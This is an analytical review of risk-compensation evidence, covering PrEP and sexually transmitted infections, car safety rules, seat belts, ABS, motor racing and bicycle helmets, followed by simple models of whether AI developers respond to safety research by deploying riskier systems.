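Von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that the link between PrEP and STIs does not indicate risk compensation. They argue that risk compensation would make infections rise after people felt protected, either at once or as they came to trust the drug. Infections rose before then, which is good evidence that taking PrEP did not cause the whole increase, but doesn't show that it caused none of it.

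Some of the early rise may not reflect a change in behaviour. If men qualify for PrEP by catching an STI, aligning their records by start date will show a cluster of infections just before that date, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Testing also increased in those weeks, and the weekly figures are not adjusted for it. Some men may also have begun taking more risks because they expected to get PrEP soon, which would be risk compensation before they started the drug. This is speculative, and the study collected no behavioural data that could test it.

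Part of the disagreement is about what "risk compensation" means. The paper defines it as a complete cancelling of the protection, which is the theory of risk homeostasis. Evidence against a complete offset doesn't rule out a partial one. The researchers expect the true ratio of infections after PrEP to infections before it to lie between 1.35 and 1.91. Any ratio in that range is an increase, but it doesn't show how much of the increase PrEP caused.

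The cohort also allowed a test that did not depend on timing. Men rarely use condoms for oral sex, so if PrEP leads them to give up condoms, rectal and genital infections should increase more than throat infections. They did not clearly do so: after correction, the ratio for gonorrhoea was 1.12 in the rectum and 1.16 in the throat, and for chlamydia it was 1.26 and 1.19. This is weak evidence because the intervals overlap widely. Having more partners could also raise infections at every site even if condom use stayed the same.

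A trial that gave some people who want PrEP everything except the drug would settle the question of cause, but von Schreeb and colleagues, like Rojas Castro and colleagues, reject it on ethical grounds. PROUD could randomly assign some men to wait a year for the drug only because it began before the drug's benefit in ordinary clinics was clear.

### Other baselines give other answers

In *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, McManus, Grulich and colleagues (2020) found a similar early rise in New South Wales. They studied 2,404 men who had taken at least two STI tests in the year before PrEP. On average, 19.5% tested positive for chlamydia or gonorrhoea each quarter before PrEP and 22.9% each quarter on it, a 17% increase. But the share testing positive had already been rising by 8% a quarter before PrEP, and it levelled off afterwards. After allowing for that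 trend, they found no jump at enrolment (ratio 1.01, interval 0.92 to 1.10).

This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with an average taken over the whole period before PrEP, but it is not evidence that PrEP made men more careful. An 8% rise every quarter would add up to 85% over two years, and there was little reason to expect that to continue. If men seek PrEP when their risk is near a peak, the rise will end around that time with or without the drug.

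The result also depends on the 90 days around enrolment, when clinics were screening everyone. Without those days, the change in trend was no longer statistically significant, and rectal gonorrhoea jumped by 46% (4% to 105%) when men started PrEP. McManus and colleagues checked several infections at several sites, so one such jump could be chance. But if men were using fewer condoms, we would expect to see the effect in rectal gonorrhoea.

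A short baseline can hide an increase. *Routine Data Analysis of HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Use*, based on insurance records of 7,102 users in Germany, reports almost identical rates before and after the first prescription for chlamydia (17.5 and 17.6 per 100 person-years) and gonorrhoea (29.1 and 30.7). The records begin in January 2019, and statutory insurers started paying for PrEP that September. Someone who started then had only eight months of earlier records, and if Germans resembled Danes, their risk was already higher for much of that time. Some may also have paid for PrEP themselves before their first insured prescription, so the "before" period may include time on the drug.

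The lowest estimate comes from *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members*. Among 755 men, the risk of an STI was 79% lower on PrEP than off it, after adjusting for their reasons for starting. Infections that led men to seek PrEP may have inflated the count for the time off it. That explanation is more likely than PrEP making men so much more cautious. The same study estimated a higher risk of throat and rectal gonorrhoea on PrEP, but too imprecisely to establish an increase.

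### More exposure without more recorded infections

Data on behaviour and data on infections can also support different conclusions. In *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 397 young Black and Hispanic men who have sex with men in Los Angeles. Every six months the men answered a questionnaire and took tests for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, whether or not they were on PrEP.

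When men were on PrEP, they reported 2.51 more partners without condoms over the next six months than when they were not (interval 1.51 to 3.51). This is a large difference, since the average at the start of the study was 4.2. It remained after adjustment for each man's earlier number of such partners, so selection is a less likely explanation, though a man could still start PrEP because he expects his sex life to change. New gonorrhoea and chlamydia infections did not increase with PrEP. The hazard ratio, which compares infection rates, was 0.75 (0.45 to 1.27).

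Mesner and colleagues suggest that more frequent testing and prompt treatment made up for the added exposure. Men on PrEP had 2.28 times the odds of getting an STI test outside the study.

A less comforting explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge, is that extra testing may have reduced the number of infections counted among PrEP users. In most PrEP studies, extra testing inflates that number. Suppose two men catch chlamydia in the second month after a study visit. The one on PrEP has a routine test elsewhere in the third month, takes antibiotics and tests negative at the next study visit. The one not on PrEP has no test until that visit, in the sixth month, when his infection is found. The study therefore counts only the second man's infection.

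The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence. The interval for the hazard ratio extends to a 27% increase, so the result is consistent with the 12% rise in PrEPX. Exposure probably rose, but the study seems to have been too small, and its tests too far apart, to show whether infections rose too.

### Self-report, background trends and repeat infections

Reporting errors matter most if PrEP changes them. If everyone overstates condom use by the same amount, the measured difference between two groups is still correct. But PrEP users may hear more advice about condoms and feel more pressure to say they follow it, or they may answer more frankly once they no longer fear a lecture about HIV. In Senegal, Toh and colleagues also tried a second indirect method. Unlike the list of statements, it gave about the same estimate of condom use as direct questions did, so it is unclear how well either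 indirect method removes the error. Biological markers don't depend on honest answers, but they detect only recent sex and can't show whether it was with a client or a boyfriend.

STIs may also be rising for everyone. In Sweden, gonorrhoea had been increasing by about 15% a year before the pandemic. Herder and colleagues compared the two years before PrEP with a follow-up of similar length, so the midpoints of the two periods are nearly two years apart. A 15% yearly trend would produce a rise of roughly 30% over that time, more than half of the 56% they observed. A group without PrEP, followed over the same months, would show how much of the rise was general.

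Finally, a few people can account for most of a change. The 270 chlamydia and gonorrhoea infections in the Swedish follow-up occurred in 71 people, one of whom had 18. The number of people diagnosed fell slightly, from 42 a year before PrEP to 39 a year on it. Repeat infections in the same person are not independent events, but the interval for the Swedish rate ratio (1.30 to 1.89) is about as narrow as it would be if they were, so the real uncertainty is larger.

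### Five checks for a claim of risk compensation

The same problems can arise wherever people study the response to a protection, including in AI.

- **Did people know about the protection and believe in it?** If not, it can't have made them feel safer.
- **Did measurement change at the same time?** A company that adds monitoring along with a safeguard will probably record more incidents, even if nothing else changes.
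- **Did behaviour change only after the protection arrived?** An earlier rise suggests selection or a background trend, unless people were acting in anticipation. The baseline should be long enough to show such a rise.
- **Is there a comparison group?** Random assignment is best. Otherwise, the study needs similar people without the protection, followed over the same months.
- **Did harm rise, or only exposure?** A rise in exposure caused by the protection is enough to show compensation, but not to show that the protection backfired.

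## How often has risk compensation been found in other fields?

Outside medicine, most of the measured evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety research. Drivers have often changed how they drive after getting a safety device, but this has rarely cancelled the device's benefit. Much of this research would fail the five checks above because it infers behaviour from national death counts. The best exception is an experiment in Munich, in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with different brakes.

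### The American safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman's 1975 study used data from 1947 to 1972. He projected what the death rate would have been without the rules, using the trend from the years before them and allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers. The actual rate was no lower than the projection.

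This comparison depends on an accurate projection of deaths without the rules. Suppose 50,000 people would have died in some year without the rules, and 45,000 died with them. If the projection is 10% too low, it also gives 45,000, and the comparison shows no lives saved instead of 5,000. That result would look the same as full compensation, even if no driver had changed how they drove.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data series to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer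 Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) avoids the projection by comparing individual vehicles. It used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for vehicle age and type. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Better brakes may explain some of the reduction in these collisions, which could mask a little compensation, but the figures are hard to reconcile with full compensation.

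Peltzman's wording was sometimes milder than his reputation suggests. The summary of his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

### Seat belts and airbags

According to Vrolix, a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in an accident by 40–50%. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if more of them are hurt or killed after a belt law, riskier driving is one plausible reason.

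Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose analysis Vrolix summarises, used monthly figures from 1969 to 1984 and estimated a 23% fall in casualties among car drivers. Deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. Adams made a more targeted comparison between vehicles the law covered and those it didn't. Other researchers adjusted Adams's figures for the distance each kind of vehicle travelled, which reduced the effect. Dulisse then argued that both analyses had included irrelevant data, and estimated that the number of injured pedestrians and cyclists rose by 7–13%.

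In the United States, Evans and Graham (a different Evans from the one cited earlier) pooled data from 50 states for 1975 to 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8% under seat belt laws. This matched engineers' predictions, so there was no sign that riskier driving offset the benefit to belt wearers. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. The increase is surprising in those states because weak enforcement presumably leads fewer people to wear belts, which should produce less compensation.

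Driving experiments have found risk compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts, and those who started without a belt drove faster after putting one on. Janssen asked Dutch drivers who normally refused belts to wear one on a motorway, and they also sped up. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article by one of the go-kart researchers, adds that the Dutch drivers followed other cars more closely and braked later. The author is convinced both that compensation is real and that it does not negate the benefit of protection.

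But when researchers measured speeds, following distances and turning gaps in Newfoundland before and after its belt law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, they found no sign of riskier driving. The two experiments described above are weak evidence about the average driver a year after a law, because people who have always refused belts are unusual and a sudden change in front of an experimenter is more noticeable than a habit formed over months.

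Vrolix names 13 works that blame offsetting behaviour for the disappointing results of seat belts. That part of the review sets out to summarise research in favour of the hypothesis, so the count doesn't show how much research goes against it.

The airbag evidence is weaker. Peterson and colleagues compared insurance claims for car models before and after airbags became standard. Injury claims rose relative to other models in two of the four yearly comparisons, with no effect in the other two. Data on fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993 also suggested that drivers of cars with airbags caused more than their share of those crashes. Neither result shows whether airbags changed how people drove or whether riskier drivers bought the cars that had them.

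### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Drivers can feel the difference, which makes ABS a good candidate for risk compensation.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the Munich experiment, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl designed to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with and without ABS, counted accidents from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, drivers with ABS went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more near-collisions. Their accident rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

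An earlier German forecast had expected universal ABS to prevent 10–15% of severe crashes, so finding no difference suggests an offset of about 100%. But Leonard Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the two groups had different kinds of crashes. The crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, which suggests that it still reduced harm. Vrolix, however, reports no difference in severity in a follow-up year. The experiment is strong evidence that some drivers took more risk because they had ABS, but weaker evidence that they lost the whole benefit. It also covers only one fleet of professional drivers, who can earn more by arriving sooner.

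Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. In video recordings, those with ABS followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The drivers were not randomly assigned to cars with or without ABS, so something other than ABS may explain the difference.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, studied ordinary American motorists by measuring the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser and using the licence plates to look up which had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but never significantly so. They conclude that drivers are not adapting to ABS in the real world, but daytime speeds alone cannot show this, and the study did not measure how closely people followed or how late they braked. In a telephone survey from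 the same research programme, many drivers did not know what ABS did, or even whether their own car had it, which may explain the weak response.

Researchers could easily mistake the effects of antilock brakes (ABS) in American crash records for risk compensation. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed data from 1995 to 2007. ABS reduced all crashes by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, but its net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Cars with ABS hit fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9% overall, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

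Drivers could have been going faster, using the brakes wrongly, or swerving around one obstacle and leaving the road because their wheels could still steer. The rise had been about 28% in the early 1990s, before public campaigns taught people to keep their foot down on the brake pedal, which suggests misuse. In track tests, however, drivers who steered too sharply seldom left the road. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation.

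Some of the lost benefit doesn't depend on drivers changing their behavior. Evans estimates that cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be struck from behind. A car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react. Evans also cites Canadian insurance data in which claims became 9% less frequent but 10% more severe on average. The total was therefore almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10), but this need not mean that drivers took more risk.

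### Racing drivers

Racing data contain much less of this noise. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel as saying that NASCAR, the American stock-car series, appeals to researchers because they can follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars become safer.

*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong support for offsetting behaviour among NASCAR drivers, though the effect was modest. *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), an account of the study on the racing-science website Building Speed, gives the main estimate as a rise of about 2% in reckless driving when cars became 10% safer. If this means a 10% lower chance of injury per crash and 2% more crashes, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their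 old level. That is a fall of 8.2% instead of the 10% engineers would have predicted, so riskier driving offsets 18% of the expected reduction.

NASCAR is often cited as the strongest case of risk compensation. The change in drivers' behaviour is clear, but the safety measures kept most of their protective effect. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) describes the same pattern after later changes to walls and seats, with more accidents than five years earlier but fewer injuries, and no deaths in competition in 3,000 crashes.

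Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major safety rule and found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains the driver's head and neck but does not protect pit crews.

Formula One is the clearest case of risk compensation fully offsetting safety measures. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is one sport in one decade, and some changes may have reduced casualties while others increased them. Still, the result shows that full compensation is possible among people who gain a great deal from going slightly faster.

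### Cars that do part of the driving

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen time gap to the car in front. It is the road device most like an AI agent, because the driver hands over part of the driving but stays responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. Vrolix describes five experiments on it, from 1995 to 2004.

In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, people using the system drove faster, came closer to the car ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Ward and colleagues found higher speeds, shorter gaps and poorer attention to lane position on a real highway. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or gaps, but when they made the system fail, four of their twelve drivers hit the car in front. With so few drivers, the true share who would crash could plausibly be from 10% to 65%.

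Nilsson tested how drivers responded to a stationary queue, which the system could not handle. The drivers had been told about its limits, yet they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than people driving without help. Nilsson's explanation is that they expected the system to handle it. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to press the brake when the lights of the car ahead came on. With cruise control, they braked within a safe time about 33% less often, and drivers who enjoyed thrills were affected most.

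Late reactions are not always risk compensation, since a driver with less to do may get bored and lose concentration even while distrusting the system. Higher speeds are better evidence because the driver chooses them. None of the five experiments measured injuries on the road, so they can't show whether the added risk exceeds the benefit of smoother driving. They also predate today's partial automation, which also steers and leaves the driver even less to do.

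### Bicycle helmets

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risk in a laboratory task that involved no physical danger. Gamble and Walker believe the helmet made them think of safety without noticing. If so, the effect is not risk compensation in the usual sense, because participants had no reason to think the helmet made the task safer.

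Studies of actual cycling have had mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, an Israeli paper on driving that also reviews research on cyclists, cites one study in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. It also cites a third, in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet reported more risky situations.

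Helmets might also change how other people behave. In 2007, Walker measured how closely cars overtook his own bicycle and argued that drivers leave less room for a cyclist in a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and found that passes closer than a metre were linked to the cyclist's distance from the kerb but not to helmet wearing.

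Injury data clearly favour helmets. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* draws on patients at an Oslo trauma centre, but records of injured cyclists can't show whether helmet wearers crash more often. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, but leaves open whether helmets make cyclists more or less careful. It also mentions that people who choose to wear helmets may already be more careful cyclists. That selection would make helmets look more effective than they are, whereas selection in studies of PrEP probably has the opposite effect.

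### The results side by side

Road lighting is a visible safety measure, and drivers could easily respond to it by speeding up. Vrolix cites a systematic review by Elvik in which new lighting cut fatal accidents in darkness by 64% on average and injury accidents by 28%. About 19% of the estimates in that review showed an increase in accidents.

| Protection | Best design | What researchers measured | Did behaviour change? | Was the benefit cancelled? |
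|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car-safety rules | Comparison of individual vehicles | Deaths inside and outside the car | Disputed | Probably not |
| Seat belts | Before and after laws, with comparison groups; small experiments | Deaths, injuries, speed | Mixed | No |
| Airbags | Insurance claims before and after | Injury and damage claims | Unclear | Unclear |
| ABS, Munich taxis | Random assignment | Accidents, driving style | Yes | For accidents, yes; for harm, disputed |
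| ABS, US motorists | Crash records, roadside speeds | Crashes, speed | No clear change | For fatal crashes, nearly, but the cause is unknown |
| Adaptive cruise control | Simulator and track experiments | Speed, gaps, reactions | Yes | Not measured |
| Road lighting | Systematic review | Accidents in darkness | Not measured | No |
| NASCAR safety changes | Same drivers over time | Crashes, injuries | Yes | No, offset about 18% |
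| Formula One safety changes | Estimates from racing records | Driver casualties | Yes | Yes, on average |
| Bicycle helmets | Laboratory experiment; reviews of injury data | Risk-taking, injuries | Mixed | Probably not |
| PrEP | Randomised open-label trial | HIV, STIs, reported behaviour | Yes, for some | No |

Behaviour changed in five of the eleven rows, and the evidence is mixed, unclear or missing in most of the others. In six rows the safety benefit remained or probably did. Formula One is the only row where researchers attribute a full offset in actual casualties to behaviour.

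These rows are not a random sample of protections. Researchers tend to study compensation where they already suspect it, and striking results are easier to publish, so the count may exaggerate how common it is. Most rows lack long-run effects, which could bias the count the other way. PrEP is the only medical measure in the table, which omits HPV vaccination, male circumcision, face masks, COVID-19 vaccines and naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses). People have feared risk compensation from all of these.

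The last column can also omit harm to bystanders. Seat belt laws and NASCAR's safety measures both protected drivers, but researchers reported more danger to people around them. With ABS, by contrast, cars' fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%.

### Hedlund's four conditions

We can use these cases to test Hedlund's checklist, whose four conditions are visibility, effect, motivation and control. "Effect" covers how the car handles, how comfortable people are and how safe they feel.

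The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that people take more risk when they are aware of a safety measure. Taxi drivers in Munich took more risks with anti-lock brakes (ABS), while American motorists, many of whom didn't know whether they had ABS, showed no clear response. In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, those who had seen what ABS could do drove faster than those who had not. But according to Mazzae and colleagues, the second group also had ordinary brakes instead of ABS, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about ABS from the effect of having it.

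Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 tested the reverse effect, whether people take less risk when danger is more obvious. Deaths and injuries fell sharply after the switch, but according to Vrolix, accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. People had been more careful until the roads stopped feeling strange.

The evidence also fits the condition about motivation. Taxi drivers and racing drivers, who profit from speed, showed the clearest changes on the road. There is much less evidence about control, because people in all eleven cases were largely free to behave as they liked. The table has no case in which people had similar protection but someone else fixed the speed or the number of uses, which we would need to test that condition.

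The evidence is least clear for the "effect" condition. Several researchers whom Vrolix cites think that people compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that soften them. A driver feels better brakes at every junction but may never feel an airbag. The contrast between ABS and airbags in Oslo supports this view, but the evidence from racing does not. NASCAR drivers had more accidents after the arrival of a head restraint, which does nothing to prevent a crash. The estimated response of Formula One drivers was stronger when the analysis considered only the chance of dying once an accident had happened. Professional drivers who think about crashing every weekend may respond to a protection even if they don't feel it working.

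A larger weakness is that the checklist predicts too much compensation. Road lighting meets all four conditions, since it is visible, makes driving easier, and lets people drive faster and get home sooner. Yet it still prevents most of the fatal accidents it could affect. Seat belts also meet the conditions, but drivers in Newfoundland did not change how they drove.

The evidence best fits the view that people offset part of their added safety by taking more risk when they know they are safer and gain something from the extra risk. The offset is usually well below 100%. It comes closest to 100% where the reward for extra risk is large and immediate, as it was in Formula One, though NASCAR drivers had much the same incentive and kept most of the safety benefit.

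## Would a developer rationally answer safer technology with more risk?

A simple calculation shows that a rational AI developer who knows the risks exactly can respond to safer technology by accepting a *higher* chance of disaster than before. This happens when fear of disaster had been making the developer do far less than it otherwise would have. Drivers, by contrast, usually take only enough extra risk to offset part of the safety they gain.

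### One developer without rivals

Suppose a single developer is deciding how much capability to deploy. Call the amount C. It covers both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it, so it plays the part of exposure in the earlier formula. S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The system either causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't (the chance of survival) is

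P = e^(−C/S)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. If the developer deploys nothing, survival is certain. More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. If S doubles, the developer can double C at the same risk.

We can measure capability in units that each add the same value for the developer, and set the value of a catastrophe at zero. Survival is then worth C + k, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks that life today is worth living has a positive k. The developer chooses C to maximise

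expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Consider a small increase in capability. It raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the best choice is to deploy nothing. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

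P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−1 + k/S)

When k = 0, S drops out of the result, so survival is e^(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. The developer offsets the entire safety gain by adding capability, which is full compensation.

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as safety work grows, and the chance of survival falls from 1 towards 0.37. Safety work backfires. With k = 1:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected value |
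|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

If the developer had left capability at 1 when safety work rose from 2 to 4, survival would have improved from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead, the developer raised capability and survival fell to 0.47, an offset of about 178% of the potential gain. The last column shows that this choice is rational for the developer, because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. People who get little from the system but would die in the catastrophe could reasonably see it differently.

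The overshoot happens because k stays fixed. Doubling S halves the risk added by a little more capability, so the developer wants C + k to double, from 2 to 4. Since k is still 1, C has to triple, from 1 to 3. Risk goes up because capability has tripled while safety work has only doubled.

Safety work improves survival only if the developer has a negative k, meaning they think life without the system is worse than the catastrophe. With k = −1, the chance of survival rises from 0.22 to 0.29 as S goes from 2 to 4. Such a developer was already taking extreme risks and had less to gain from taking more.

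### When capability reaches a limit

These results assume that more capability always adds value. In practice a developer can only build and sell so much at any one time. Suppose C cannot go above 3, and k is still 1:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

As safety improves, survival falls and then recovers. Up to S = 4, the developer responds to each safety improvement by adding capability. After that, it has no more capability to add, so further safety work has its full effect.

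Aviation probably followed the same path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, which caused more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

So compensation is strong when fear of harm keeps a developer far below the limit, and weak when the developer is near it. At S = 2, the developer in the table deploys a third of what it would deploy without fear of harm, and at S = 4 it deploys the full amount. This change is sudden because the limit is fixed. If extra capability lost value gradually instead, the developer would always hold back slightly, and compensation would offset a small part of the safety gain even at high levels of safety.

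The 178% offset should not be taken as a forecast. Fear of crashing surely restrains racing drivers too, yet the main NASCAR estimate is an offset of about 18%. The formula gives such a large number partly because it assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability, so that twice the work always allows twice the capability at the same risk. Other formulas in which safety work helps at every level behave similarly. For instance, if survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer always chooses a survival chance of two-thirds.

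Safety work that helps only at lower levels of capability gives a developer no reason to switch to a stronger system. Suppose a developer can release a medium system worth 2 with a 20% risk of disaster, or a strong one worth 3 with a 50% risk. The expected values are 1.6 and 1.5, so it releases the medium one. A measure that halves both risks raises the values to 1.8 and 2.25, so the developer switches to the strong system and risk rises from 20% to 25%. If the measure halves only the medium system's risk, the developer still releases that system, and risk falls to 10%.

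In the calculation, the developer chooses C after seeing the safety work. If it then needs two years to build a stronger system, the safety improvement reduces risk for those two years, whatever happens later. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that others' safety work may lead the developer to do less of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar effect, in which the maker of a general-purpose system does less safety work because rules bind the companies that adapt it.

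### Are AI developers holding back?

The main objection to applying this calculation to AI is that developers show little restraint. If a company already releases the strongest system it can build to as many customers as it can find, safety work cannot lead it to release more, so the work makes everyone safer.

Developers may be more cautious when more is at stake. If a system promised enormous benefits but carried a serious risk of catastrophe, even an ambitious developer would have a reason to wait, and better safety work would weaken that reason.

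Events in 2026 give this reply some support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

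A company can make such statements without delaying any release, though. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that same month. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Developers are therefore probably holding back little now, which leaves them little room to respond to safer technology by taking more risk.

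If the companies did slow down until safety research caught up, they would be planning to go faster afterward, which is a form of risk compensation. Going faster would be harmless if the research had really made the next system safe, but dangerous if the companies were mistaken in believing it had.

### When the developer misjudges the safeguard

So far the developer has known exactly how much safety work was worth. Take the example with k = 1 again, without a limit on capability, and let true safety work rise from 2 to 4. Survival was 0.61 beforehand. What happens next depends on what the developer believes:

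| What the developer thinks S is now | Capability chosen | Actual chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (hasn't noticed the improvement) | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 (underestimates it) | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 (overestimates it) | 7 | 0.17 |

The safety improvement can backfire even without overconfidence, though overconfidence makes the outcome much worse. In this example, survival falls unless the developer fails to notice at least half of the improvement.

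A developer who always overestimates the amount of safety work by a factor of two will choose too much capability at every level of safety work, which lowers survival. But this constant bias does not change whether more safety work helps or hurts, which still depends on k. The size of the response changes only if the developer misjudges the *improvement*.

Safety evaluations change what a developer thinks S is without changing S. Suppose the true value is 2 but the developer thinks it is 4, so it deploys 3 units of capability and survival is 0.22. A test that revealed the true value would lead it to cut capability to 1, raising survival to 0.61. A falsely reassuring test would raise capability and lower survival.

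Evaluations can also bring developers' estimates of the risk closer together. If several companies are holding back, the one that thinks the danger is smallest is the most likely to go ahead, so reducing disagreement can help even when the average estimate stays the same. Some of what people call safety work works by changing these estimates, so a variable that measures only how safe the technology is doesn't represent it well.

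In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a company can sensibly be described as trading safety against usefulness if it shares outsiders' view of the risk but is under pressure from a competitor. The description also fits a company that makes concessions to well-informed staff up to a fixed cost. It fits badly when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the company will look for whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost.

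Compensation could still occur in the second situation, but it would depend on how effective a safeguard looked to outsiders. A safeguard that impressed a regulator might allow a riskier release even if it did very little. A more effective safeguard that nobody outside the company understood might not change the release at all, in which case added risk would not offset any of its benefit.

### Rivals who spend the gain on performance

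Competition gives companies another reason to convert safety into capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that compete to build a risky technology and must give up some safety for more performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company keep its old performance at lower risk, or get better performance at its old risk. A company that takes only the extra safety may lose to a rival that takes the performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains that this competition can use up the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

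The exception is the same as for a single developer. When companies are already at the limit of performance, beyond which going further would cost too much, they can't use safety gains to push performance higher, so every safety improvement lowers risk. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because they are already at the limit. If they are fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing, and risk starts to fall only once safety is cheap enough to bring them to the limit.

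This exception is incomplete because, as Modeling Cooperation acknowledges, the model ignores safety research that also helps people build more powerful systems. Such research would raise the limit and let companies compensate somewhat, though probably less than when they are far below it.

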